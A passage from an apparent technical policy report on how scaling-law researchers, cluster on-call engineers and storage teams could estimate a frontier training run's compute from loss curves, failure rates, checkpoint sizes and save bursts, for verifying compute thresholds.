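| The exponent, by 0.01 either way | 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| The floor of 1.817, by 0.03 either way | 4 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

If the exponent is 6 per cent off, the estimated number of powers of ten between the small runs and the big one is also 6 per cent off, so the error grows with the distance extrapolated. An error of 0.01 in the exponent is quite possible, since Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for each of the two exponents from which it is derived, and 0.03 for the floor. The last row assumes that the researcher refits the curve so that it still passes through its old values at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, so the small runs at those two points would not reveal the mistake.

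Fits to real runs can be even looser. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of small runs, including one from Llama 3, and searched for the highest and lowest curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. For the same loss, these curves implied amounts of compute that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't reliably find the best fit. Even so, in a synthetic example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit differed 75-fold when extended to 300 times the compute of the small runs. These differences are the extremes that the data allow, not typical errors, but Meta and OpenAI extrapolated by much more than 300 times.

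OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss well even with curves this loose because the curve is nearly flat at the high-compute end. A large error in compute therefore makes only a small error in predicted loss. Estimating compute from loss reverses the calculation, and a small error in loss then makes a large error in compute.

The shortened formula also assumes that a model is the best size for its compute, but developers often deliberately train smaller models because they are cheaper to run. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was optimal under the law. On the curve above, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach a loss of about 2.02. A researcher who assumed it was the best size for its compute would estimate 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP from that loss, but training it takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

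Model size is not much better as a clue for someone who lacks the developer's own law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had the best model growing about fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has it growing 3.3-fold. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for one budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, DeepMind's Chinchilla work implies a best size of 40 billion parameters by one method and dataset and 73 billion by another. If compute grows as the square of model size, that gap is worth a factor of 3.3 in compute. (The smaller figure comes from the method that Besiroglu and colleagues found DeepMind had fitted badly, because its software stopped too early.)

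A final loss alone therefore gives the order of magnitude of the run's compute at best. In the example, that would be enough to show that the run breached the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but not whether it passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

The laws above are for dense models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan group, argues that they do not apply to mixtures of experts and fits a law with five inputs: the amount of data, the total parameters, the active parameters, the number of active experts and the proportion of experts that every token shares. It finds that the best values of the last two do not depend on the amount of data, so a researcher could choose them without knowing the token budget. But the best share of active parameters falls as the model grows, so whoever recommends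 it has to know roughly how large the model will be.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), who work at Amazon, found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that a compute budget alone doesn't determine how sparse a model should be. Within the range they tested, predicted loss kept falling as the model became sparser, so the formula always gave the sparsest available model as the best. But very sparse models use the chips inefficiently. In one example, with four servers for five days, the sparsest design needed more compute than the servers could deliver in that time, and the best feasible design was less sparse.

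Their method therefore takes the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the training window as inputs, and predicts the utilisation of each candidate design. Those are all the terms in the hardware formula for training compute. A developer could have its systems engineers run that part and give the researcher only a list of how many tokens each design could be trained on in the time available. That would hide the cluster, but the researcher could still calculate the scale from the active parameters and the tokens. As with dense models, someone who only fits the scaling law can stop before this step, but whoever chooses the design can't. Sarkar and colleagues want a single optimisation to choose the design together with the token budget and the division of work across the chips. It is unclear how many developers work this way. The paper describes the two-stage approach, with the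 scaling law first and the hardware afterwards, as the convention.

Reinforcement learning brings the researcher closer to the real run. Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, measure the share of problems a model solves and fit an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run itself rather than relying on smaller models, and the next 50,000 followed the predicted curve closely. A researcher who works like this sees how much compute the real run has used up to the point of the fit, though in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. The run trained a model with only 8 billion parameters, so it is evidence of a method, not of how the largest runs are done.

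A developer could disguise the units, because the curve depends only on the ratio of M to C and fits equally well if C counts something other than FLOP. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports some of its fits in training steps. A researcher who knows only the steps can still forecast scores, but would need the model's size and the number of tokens generated and trained on at each step to work out the FLOP.

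This researcher is harder to cut off once the curve is drawn. The same paper found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) can match the early results equally well. The better predictor varies from run to run and can be identified only from later evaluations. Whoever makes that judgement must therefore keep receiving scores from the real run, each with some measure of how far training has gone. The scores alone would reveal little about scale near the end. For example, a model with a starting pass rate of 25 per cent, a ceiling of 61 per cent and B equal to 1 reaches 58 per cent at 11 times M and 60 per cent at 35 times M. That two-point difference could easily be noise, yet it corresponds to a threefold difference in compute.

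## Cluster reliability and on-call engineers

Hardware on a large cluster fails several times a day, so developers keep engineers on call to find the faulty machine and restart training. Reliability engineers deal with broken servers, scheduling engineers decide which servers each job gets, and network engineers keep data moving between servers. These engineers have to know which machines a job is using and how long it has been running, which, with a guess at utilisation, gives a rough figure for training compute. They seldom need to know how many parameters the model has or how much text it will be trained on.

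### From a failed chip to a restarted run

In synchronous training, each chip does its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so if one fails, the rest wait for data that never arrives. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a case at ByteDance in which one chip became defective and every chip in the job got stuck almost at once, without an error message on any machine. The job ended 10 minutes later, when the communication software reached its time limit. Engineers could reproduce the fault only by training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. ByteDance now records how much data each chip has prepared and sent. These records detected problems within 15 seconds in 90 per cent of cases and identified the responsible chip within 20 seconds in 60 per cent.

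*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software on every server that checks the network, the chips and the operating system every few seconds. If a chip or disk has died, a controlling program stops the job, removes the server and brings in a spare. It lets a couple of network alerts pass before acting, because connections often recover by themselves. When nothing points to a particular server, the program pauses training and tests the chips in each server, then the links between neighbouring servers. If every test passes, it restarts the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code, because engineers change the code during a run and may have introduced a bug.

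As a last resort, the program reruns a cut-down version of the job on small groups of servers. With 24 servers, it tests six groups of four, then shuffles the servers into six new groups and tests again. The faulty server is the one that was in a failing group both times. Over 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips, removing a server straight after an alert resolved 33 per cent of failures, a plain restart 23 per cent, reverting to older code 9 per cent and the group tests 1 per cent.

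Whoever decides how many spare servers to keep also needs to know the total number of servers. ByteDance estimates each server's daily chance of failing and keeps enough spares to cover 99 per cent of cases. Llama 3's cluster had 2,048 servers and, by the count Deng and colleagues quote, 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. If each interruption took out one server and replacing it took a day, the cluster would need 15 spares under ByteDance's rule.

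A server can also slow a run down without failing. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip at 60°C ran at 1.93 GHz and one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz. In synchronous training, every other chip must wait for the slow one. Guard, Amazon's system for catching such servers, compares each server's temperature, clock speed, power draw and network traffic with those of the other servers on the same job. If training hasn't slowed, the suspect server stays in the job. If training has slowed by about 10 per cent, Guard replaces the server at the next checkpoint, and at 20 per cent or more it restarts the job immediately. Suspect servers then go through an hour or two of tests. A person steps in to retire any server that comes back three times in a week.

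### What the screens show

The details differ between companies, but the work requires roughly this information:

| Screen | Contents | What an engineer can learn about scale |
|---|---|---|
| Node inventory | Every server, its type of chip, and whether it is in use, spare or withdrawn | Number of chips and their peak speed |
| Scheduler | Servers assigned to each job, start time, time running | Chips and hours for each job |
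| Power and temperature | Power draw, clock speed and energy use of each chip | Whether the chips are busy, and for how long |
| Network | Traffic and errors on each link; which chips exchange data | Which chips are working on the same job |
| Job health | Time per step, stalled or slow servers | Current speed |
| Incident log | Failures, repairs and restarts | Size of the cluster, roughly |

Job size is the hardest detail to hide. A reliability engineer can't replace a server without knowing which job it belonged to, and a scheduling engineer has to find enough healthy servers for the whole job before it can start. Failures also reveal job size, because if one chip breaks and 16,383 others go idle with it, the drop in power shows that they were all working on one job.

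The scheduling staff at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre knew a good deal about the Apertus training run. Their machine has 10,752 chips of the kind that trained the model, divided among several groups of users. Coles and colleagues report that staff temporarily moved servers to the project by hand so that it could meet its deadlines. Because the scheduler limits how long one job can last, the run consisted of many consecutive jobs, and a setting ensured that only one copy of a given training job could run at a time. Anyone with the scheduler's records could therefore follow the run from one job to the next.

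Network engineers on the project needed to know the number of chips because some faults appeared only at large scale. One slowdown got worse as they added servers, and they traced it to urgent control messages getting stuck behind ordinary traffic.

Network traffic can reveal the size of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. After every step, each chip exchanges its share of the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the parameters) with its counterparts in the other groups. With Meta's method and N groups, each chip sends 2(N − 1) ÷ N times the size of its share. Suppose there are 12 groups of 8,192 chips, and a network engineer sees each chip send 0.9 gigabytes to the other groups at every step. Each chip's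 share is then 0.9 ÷ 1.83, or 0.49 gigabytes, and the 8,192 shares in a group total about 4,000 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model has about 2 trillion parameters. At four bytes, it has half as many. For a mixture of experts, the count includes the inactive parameters.

### A cluster shared by five organisations

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail, though on a much smaller cluster. Lablup, a South Korean company that makes cluster-management software, analysed 55 days of metrics and 73 days of operating logs from 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, 504 in all. Sixty of the servers trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model from the Korean company Upstage, and three were spares. The model has 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above the threshold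 at which the draft treaty bans training, so a verifier can't assume that only clusters with tens of thousands of chips matter.

Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Lablup managed the cluster, Nvidia supplied the hardware and VAST Data the storage. All five used the same monitoring system, which collected 751 metrics, most of them about individual servers, every 30 seconds. They needed it to find out why training took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes. Tests on two to four servers had shown no problem, and with 60 servers running, each one's traffic still looked normal. The companies had to compare records from the application, the scheduler, the network and the storage to discover that the 60 servers together were flooding the storage system with small requests. They got the start-up time below eight minutes. If a developer didn't give its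 suppliers access to shared monitoring, fewer outsiders would know the scale of the run, but problems like this one would take longer to solve.

The monitoring system did not record training speed, and operators noticed slow servers only when one session ran more slowly than another. Lablup recommends recording tokens per second in future, which would also allow operators to calculate utilisation. Several companies therefore kept a run of this size going without a token counter on their shared screens. (For the study, Lablup also used records from the experiment-tracking service, so at least some of its staff could see more than the cluster metrics.)

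During the 55 days, the cluster had 17 recorded failures:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Faults in the links between chips in a server | 5 |
| Memory errors | 2 |
| Chips that dropped off the server's internal connection | 2 |
| Chips that stopped while running a program | 1 |
| Unreachable servers | 2 |
| Others, including slowdowns | 5 |

Counted by server, there were 21 failures in 14 stoppages. For ten of them, the chip's error code identified the server and the time, but no single metric stood out across all the types of failure. Across 224 multi-server sessions over 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the main job. Operators often kept a suspect server out by giving it a small job of its own, which required them to know which servers the main job was using.

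Lablup also compared automatic restarts with those that people started:

| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Training resumed | 4 of 12 series of attempts (33%) | 13 of 104 sessions (12.5%) |
| Median wait before the next attempt | 11 minutes | 2 minutes (range 0 to 430) |
| Median downtime before a successful recovery | 1.9 hours (4 cases) | 3.3 hours (17 cases) |

The success rates are not comparable, because an automatic series could include many attempts. The 12 series contained 61 retries. If each successful series ended with its first success, about 7 per cent of retries worked, a lower rate than for manual starts. One series failed 30 times in a row. Automatic restarts helped at night and at weekends, when manual recovery could take as long as 53 hours. Four successes are too few to establish much more, but the study does show that this cluster still depended on people.

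### Estimating compute from chips and days

Suppose an on-call engineer at Meta knew only that 16,384 H100s had been working on one job for 54 days, which is 4.67 million seconds. At the chips' 16-bit peak speed, the cluster could have performed at most

16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (4.67 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate is 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The engineer can calculate this without knowing the number of parameters or training tokens.

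Llama 3's actual total is at the top of this range, although utilisation never got near 50 per cent. Wan and colleagues and Lablup both give 54 days as the length of pre-training, but this is probably too short. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would have needed about 68 days, so the count of interruptions presumably covers only part of it. An engineer who joined the rota two weeks late would underestimate the total in the same way unless the scheduler still showed when the run began.

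Apertus provides another check. If its chips have the same peak speed as the H100, its 6 million chip-hours give 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes both the estimate from its training speed, 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the EU threshold, so an engineer who had only the chip-hours couldn't have told whether the run exceeded the threshold.

Assuming utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent can also be badly wrong. On the Amazon workload that Liu and colleagues describe, average utilisation was 5 per cent with only standard hardware tests and 17 per cent with the full Guard system. Assuming 40 per cent would overestimate compute eightfold in the first case and more than twofold in the second. The "GPU utilisation" on an ordinary monitoring screen shows only how much of the time a chip is busy, so it doesn't help. On Lablup's cluster it stayed above 99 per cent during stable training. An engineer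 who put that number into the formula would get two to three times the true compute on a well-run cluster, and far more on a badly run one.

### Working out cluster size from failures

Some staff deal with broken hardware without seeing the node inventory, for example technicians who replace parts. They may still be able to estimate the number of chips from how often the run stops. Llama 3's 419 interruptions give

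16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 51,000 chip-hours per interruption

At the same rate, a cluster that stops every half hour has about 51,000 ÷ 0.5, or roughly 100,000, chips. Lablup cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes. This agreement may be weak evidence, since the estimate could rest on the same Llama 3 data.

Other clusters have quite different rates. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 chips, but a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. (They describe the 18 minutes once as an estimate and once as production data.) With eight chips to a server, this is how much the choice of rate matters:

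| Source of the rate | Chip-hours per interruption | Chips implied by a stop every half hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 480 chips in training, runs that ended abnormally | 27,000 | 54,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Lablup, all 504 chips, recorded failures | 39,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 chips | 51,000 | 101,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 167,000 |

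An engineer who applied the per-chip failure rate from Meta's 32,000-chip job to a cluster that failed every 18 minutes would estimate that the cluster had 278,000 chips, nearly three times the actual number.

The calculation assumes that one job uses all the chips, that any chip's failure stops it, that chips fail at a constant rate, and that everyone counts the same events. Few clusters meet all these conditions. On Lablup's cluster, one server accounted for three of the ten failures with error codes. Hardware also changes with age and repair. Faulty processors were once the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's job but caused only 7 per cent after engineers worked on the problem, while a firmware bug in storage drives helped make another category much larger. At Amazon, the average time to failure rose from 6.6 to 16.7 hours with Guard, so someone who assumed a fixed failure rate would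 have concluded that the cluster had shrunk by 60 per cent.

Counting every restart as a failure causes a larger error. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code. Someone who counted all 28 as failures and applied Llama 3's failure rate would estimate nearly 6,000 chips.

The longer an engineer watches, the less chance distorts the estimate. If failures are independent, a week at Llama 3's rate brings about 54 interruptions, give or take 7, while a 12-hour shift brings only about four, give or take two. The best failure rate to use is one measured on the same cluster when the engineer knew how many chips were in use. A rate from another cluster gives the size only to within a factor of two or three, but that can still expose a grossly false declaration. If a developer declares 20,000 chips but its main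 job stops every half hour, it is having one failure every 10,000 chip-hours, nearly three times the worst rate in the table. The verifier would then have to find out whether the hardware is exceptionally bad, people are restarting the job on purpose, or the cluster is larger than declared.

Restart time is another clue to a run's scale. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. These times depend heavily on Meta's software, so they would be useful mainly to someone who had seen the same system at a known size.

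### One run or many, and what automation leaves to people

ByteDance's platform handled 778,135 training jobs in three months, about 8,500 a day, and an engineer there doesn't need to know which jobs belong to the same training run. The link between two jobs is clear after a failure, because the restarted job has to continue from a checkpoint of the old one. It is less clear when a developer starts another stage of training with a new configuration and a different number of chips. A secretive developer could give each stage a new job name, and an engineer who saw two five-week jobs might not know that they trained the same model.

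Partial restarts would also prevent a technician from telling the size of a job by how many chips go idle after a failure. With the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, only the group containing the failed chip stops, while the others carry on. The team estimates that at 100,000 chips this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent, so a developer has good reason to adopt it. Each group sits within one building, so a technician with access to only that building might see a tenth of the run, or less if the developer uses other sites too.

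Automation also resolves many incidents before anyone hears of them. At Amazon, a measure of human intervention fell from 5.6 hours to half an hour as the company added the parts of Guard, though the paper doesn't make clear whether these are hours per incident. A developer with good automation can cover its rota with fewer people, who then see fewer alerts. The incidents that still need people tend to require more knowledge of the model. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, software handled most hardware faults well, but numerical errors, which accounted for 37 of the 678 interruptions, often needed manual investigation. These errors came from seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, engineers traced the damage to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, in one part of one layer. They then looked up which server held those parameters, which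 required knowing how the model was laid out across the cluster.

The people who build the automation may know the intended scale even earlier. Salpekar and colleagues tested their software on ordinary processors, simulating 100,000 chips, well before the real chips were available. They found that one coordination step would take nine seconds at that size and cut it to 0.7 seconds. If an agreement requires advance approval, these engineers could testify to the cluster's planned size before any run began, but not to how long the developer meant to use it.

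## Checkpoint and storage teams

Storage engineers maintain the system that holds checkpoints, which let a job resume after a failure. They also store the training data, and they have to make sure that hundreds or thousands of servers can read and write at the same time. They see how big the files are, though they don't need to know the loss or the learning rate. The size of a checkpoint gives a good estimate of the number of parameters, but estimating training compute from that number is much harder.

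### From file size to parameter count

A checkpoint has to contain everything the run needs to carry on as if nothing had happened. In a common setup, the chips do most of their arithmetic on a 16-bit copy of the parameters, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters, keeps a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes), because some values are too small for the 16-bit format. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. That makes 14 bytes, the figure that *TierCheck* (2026) gives for a full snapshot. *LLMTailor* (2026) likewise puts a checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the 16-bit model. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters,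 which is exactly 14 bytes each. If Llama 3 405B followed the same pattern, each checkpoint took up

(4.05 × 10¹¹) × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB

Developers don't all save the same things. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that leaves out the 16-bit copy of the weights and rebuilds it from the 32-bit copy after loading. Its checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up 2.0 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, kept Adam's two averages for its V3 model in 16 bits, which reduces the total to 8 bytes per parameter, or 10 with the extra copy of the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, needs no averages. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the 16-bit weights 16-fold and the optimiser's values twofold. The table shows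 how these differences affect an observer who assumes 14 bytes per parameter for a model with 405 billion parameters.

| What the checkpoint contains | Bytes per parameter | File size | Parameters the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit copy, two 32-bit averages | 14 | 5.7 TB | 405 billion |
| The same without the 16-bit weights | 12 | 4.9 TB | 347 billion |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit copy, two 16-bit averages | 10 | 4.1 TB | 289 billion |
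| 32-bit copy, two 16-bit averages | 8 | 3.2 TB | 231 billion |
| Everything, compressed at *BitSnap*'s rates | 6.1 | 2.5 TB | 177 billion |

Lablup measured 1,295 GB per checkpoint on the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open. That works out to 93 billion parameters at 14 bytes per parameter, or 108 billion at 12 bytes. The model has 102 billion, so an engineer there could have estimated its size to within 10 per cent without knowing exactly what the software saved.

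Only someone who sees the whole checkpoint can estimate the parameter count from its size. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that the amount saved per chip stayed nearly constant as models grew, because bigger models ran on more chips. The load can also be uneven. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's chips saved between 1 MB and 4 GB each. On Lablup's cluster, 48 of the 60 training servers wrote about 26 GB each per save, and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. A technician who saw one of those 12 and multiplied by 60 would conclude that the model had 9 billion parameters.

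### From parameter count to compute

The formula for training compute also needs the number of tokens, and a checkpoint's size does not depend on how long the model has trained. An observer could fall back on a rule of thumb. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and many people use that ratio as a default. With N parameters, the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

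For 405 billion parameters this gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the true figure, because Meta used 38.5 tokens per parameter. Squaring N also makes any error in the parameter count larger in the compute estimate. Someone who assumes 14 bytes per parameter when the checkpoint stores 12 underestimates the parameters by 14 per cent and the compute by 27 per cent.

Mixture-of-experts models cause much larger errors. A checkpoint has to contain every expert, even though each token uses only some of them, so its size reflects the total number of parameters, while compute depends on the number active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An observer who knew the token count but counted all the parameters would estimate 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

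Learning the number of active parameters doesn't necessarily help somebody who is still guessing the number of tokens:

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from total parameters, 20 tokens each | Estimate from active parameters, 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 / 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
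| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Solar Open | 102 / 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²² |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter, so the better-informed observer's estimate is 20 times too low. For Solar Open, the cruder method gives a nearly correct estimate, but only because two errors of almost tenfold cancel out. There is also no standard correction, because the active share of parameters varies between models. In the eight configurations that Tao and colleagues tested for speed, it ranged from 12 per cent of a 13-billion-parameter model to 2.5 per cent of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, so counting every parameter would overstate compute by a factor of 8 to 41.

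A storage engineer can't tell from file size which of two models used more compute. At 8 bytes per parameter, a DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint would take up 5.4 TB, almost the same as Llama 3's 5.7 TB at 14 bytes per parameter, but Llama 3 used more than 11 times as much compute.

Anyone who can open the checkpoint doesn't need these estimates. Besides the parameters and averages, Tao and colleagues' checkpoints contain the run's configuration, a list of the data files, and counters for steps, tokens and passes through the data. These items take up almost no space, and they give both the number of active parameters and the number of tokens processed so far. Storage administrators can often read the files on the systems they run, although they don't need to read them to move and protect them.

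### The training data on disk

The size of the tokenised dataset indicates how many tokens the model was trained on, which the checkpoint's size does not. Before training, software converts the text into a series of integers, one for each token. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, and recent models tend to have larger vocabularies (Llama 3's has 128,000), so each token usually takes four bytes. Coles and colleagues report that the data for Apertus, the Swiss model, filled about 63 TB in some 2,800 files. At four bytes per token, that is 15.75 trillion tokens, within 1 per cent of the 15.6 trillion implied by the run's speed and chip-hours.

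An engineer who saw a 980 GB checkpoint next to this dataset could therefore make a good estimate without opening either:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.575 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate works so well because Apertus is a dense model and was apparently trained on the data about once. File sizes don't show whether a developer left some of the stored text unused or trained on it several times. The developer could also deliver the data in instalments and delete each one after use, so that the full dataset was never on the cluster. The estimate also fails for sparse models. At four bytes per token, the sparse DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take up 59 TB, and the dense Llama 3's would take up 62 TB.

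Producing the dataset also left evidence of its size. The Swiss team's software tokenised between 51 and 72 million tokens per second on each server and took about 60 server-hours to process the whole dataset, which at the top speed comes to 15.6 trillion tokens. Tokenisation loaded the shared storage so heavily that other users temporarily had trouble using it, and the centre's staff had to coordinate closely with the people running the job. A developer can keep this stage away from the training cluster's staff. IBM does this for ordinary engineering reasons. It collects, filters and tokenises text in a separate cloud environment, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

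Read traffic during training is a poorer guide to a run's scale. The load on storage rose when the Swiss team moved from its 70-billion-parameter model to one with 8 billion. The smaller model ran on fewer servers and used less compute per token, but it put more load on storage because it processed text faster. On Lablup's cluster, each server loaded about 200 GB into its own memory over roughly the first 25 minutes, after which read traffic fell almost to zero.

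### The series of saves

Each save causes a burst of writes to storage and a brief dip in chip activity. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days by looking for moments when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB per second.

| Stage of training | Saves | Median interval | Estimated time per save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 4,000-token texts | 466 | 2.23 hours | 18 seconds |
| Extension to 32,000-token texts | 36 | 3.32 hours | 32 seconds |
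| Extension to 100,000-token texts | 21 | 1.36 hours | 30 seconds |

Multiplying the number of saves by the intervals between them gives 1,185 hours of training, 8 per cent less than the 1,294 hours in the experiment tracker. A storage engineer who watched only the bursts would know roughly how long the run had lasted. From changes in the interval, the engineer could also tell when the developer had started a new stage, but not its purpose.

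The bursts also show how many servers are involved. In 88 per cent of the 406 bursts that Lablup analysed in detail, at least 50 servers were writing at once. With eight chips to a server, that means at least 400 chips, and the true figure was 480. With this count and the duration, the storage team can make the same estimate from chips and days as an on-call engineer. On other systems, the count could be much further below the true figure. When several chips hold the same data, the software that Tao and colleagues describe writes it only once, so some servers may write little. Restarts may not reveal the missing servers either, because one machine often reads a piece of the checkpoint and passes it to the others that need it.

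If the developer saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, the number of saves can also be used to calculate how many tokens the model has trained on. The Apertus team saved every 250 steps. At 16.8 million tokens per step, the figure from its scaling tests, each save represents another 4.2 billion tokens, and 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3,700 saves. The step number often appears in the checkpoint's folder name, but a storage engineer would have to get the number of tokens per step from someone else.

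Growth in used disk space is less reliable than counting bursts. Lablup's 523 saves wrote about 677 TB, but usage rose by only about 510 TB, so somebody must have deleted files.

The interval itself says little about the size of the cluster. A standard formula, which the Apertus team used, balances the time lost to saving against the work lost in a failure:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

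An engineer who knew the interval between saves and the time per save could solve this formula for the time between failures, and from that estimate the number of chips. The operators of Lablup's cluster saved only about a third as often as the formula recommends, so the engineer would calculate 495 hours between failures when the real figure was 56, and would conclude that the cluster was a ninth of its true size.

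### What a storage team has to be told

The people who plan the storage must know how large each checkpoint will be, how often the run will save, how many checkpoints to keep, how many servers will write at once and how much data they will read. If a save of 5.7 TB has to finish within 30 seconds, the system must write 190 GB per second. A single fast solid-state drive would take 27 minutes at 3.5 GB per second, the speed *BitSnap* uses as its example. If a developer told its storage team to expect a model half the actual size, every save would take twice as long as intended.

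The system's advertised speed isn't a sufficient guide to its actual performance. Lablup's storage could in principle write 250 GB per second, enough to save each checkpoint in about 5 seconds. Write speed during the bursts averaged 40 GB per second, or 16.0 per cent of that maximum (probably somewhat understated, since monitoring took readings only every 30 seconds). Restarts read at 151 GB per second, 21.5 per cent of the maximum read speed, and took a median of 31 minutes to load the checkpoint and data. Write requests spent 93 per cent of their time in a queue because so many servers sent them at once, so the team can't predict the system's performance without a realistic number of servers.

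Small-scale testing doesn't replace that number. The storage fault that delayed the start of Solar Open's training appeared only with 60 servers running. To fix it, the developer split its data files so that each process read its own, and the storage engineers changed how the system deleted files and fetched data in advance. The Swiss centre also found problems that appeared only at scale, such as the time thousands of chips took to load the same 20 GB software image.

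A developer with enough money could avoid telling the storage team much beforehand by buying far more storage than it needs. Meta's system for Llama 3 had 240 PB on 7,500 servers, enough for about 42,000 checkpoints of 5.7 TB, so the people who built it could have learned very little about any one model from the system's size beyond an upper limit. It is harder to buy that much excess speed. The system could sustain 2 TB per second, with peaks of 7, and checkpoints still saturated it for short periods. Once the run starts, whoever has to deal with that congestion will see the size of the bursts and how many servers produce them.

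### Encryption and shared storage

If the training software encrypts each checkpoint before sending it, storage engineers can no longer read the token counter, the configuration or the parameters. But encryption barely changes a file's length, and it doesn't change when the file arrives or where it comes from. Lablup's count of 523 saves would have been the same if every file had been encrypted.

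To hide the volume as well, the developer has to change what it writes. It could compress the checkpoints, which makes the run look smaller. At *BitSnap*'s rates, an engineer who assumed 14 bytes per parameter would underestimate the parameter count by a factor of 2.3 and, using the 20-token rule, infer about a fifth of the compute that the rule would give for the correct count. The developer could also use existing software to keep most checkpoints in the training servers' own memory and send only a few to central storage. This wouldn't necessarily arouse suspicion, because it also makes recovery faster. Saving in the background while training continues, as the Apertus team did, wouldn't necessarily arouse suspicion either, and it can spread a burst over a longer time. Padding the files or adding dummy saves wouldn't help a developer trying to stay under a limit, because it makes a run look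 bigger.

Sharing storage with other projects makes the scale of a training run harder to infer, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Lablup could identify saves easily because one training run used nearly the whole cluster. The Swiss centre's file system served many groups, and unrelated work disturbed it often enough to make training speed fluctuate. On a system like that, six models with 70 billion parameters that happened to save at the same moment would look like one model with about 420 billion. Operators can usually separate the traffic by project, because they have to enforce quotas or send bills, but a developer could spread one run over several accounts. Regular timing would still reveal some runs. During pre-training, Lablup's saves came every 133 minutes, typically within about five minutes of schedule, and a terabyte arriving that regularly would be easy to spot among irregular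 traffic from other users. It would be much harder to spot at a company where dozens of teams were training their own models.

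## Evaluation staff

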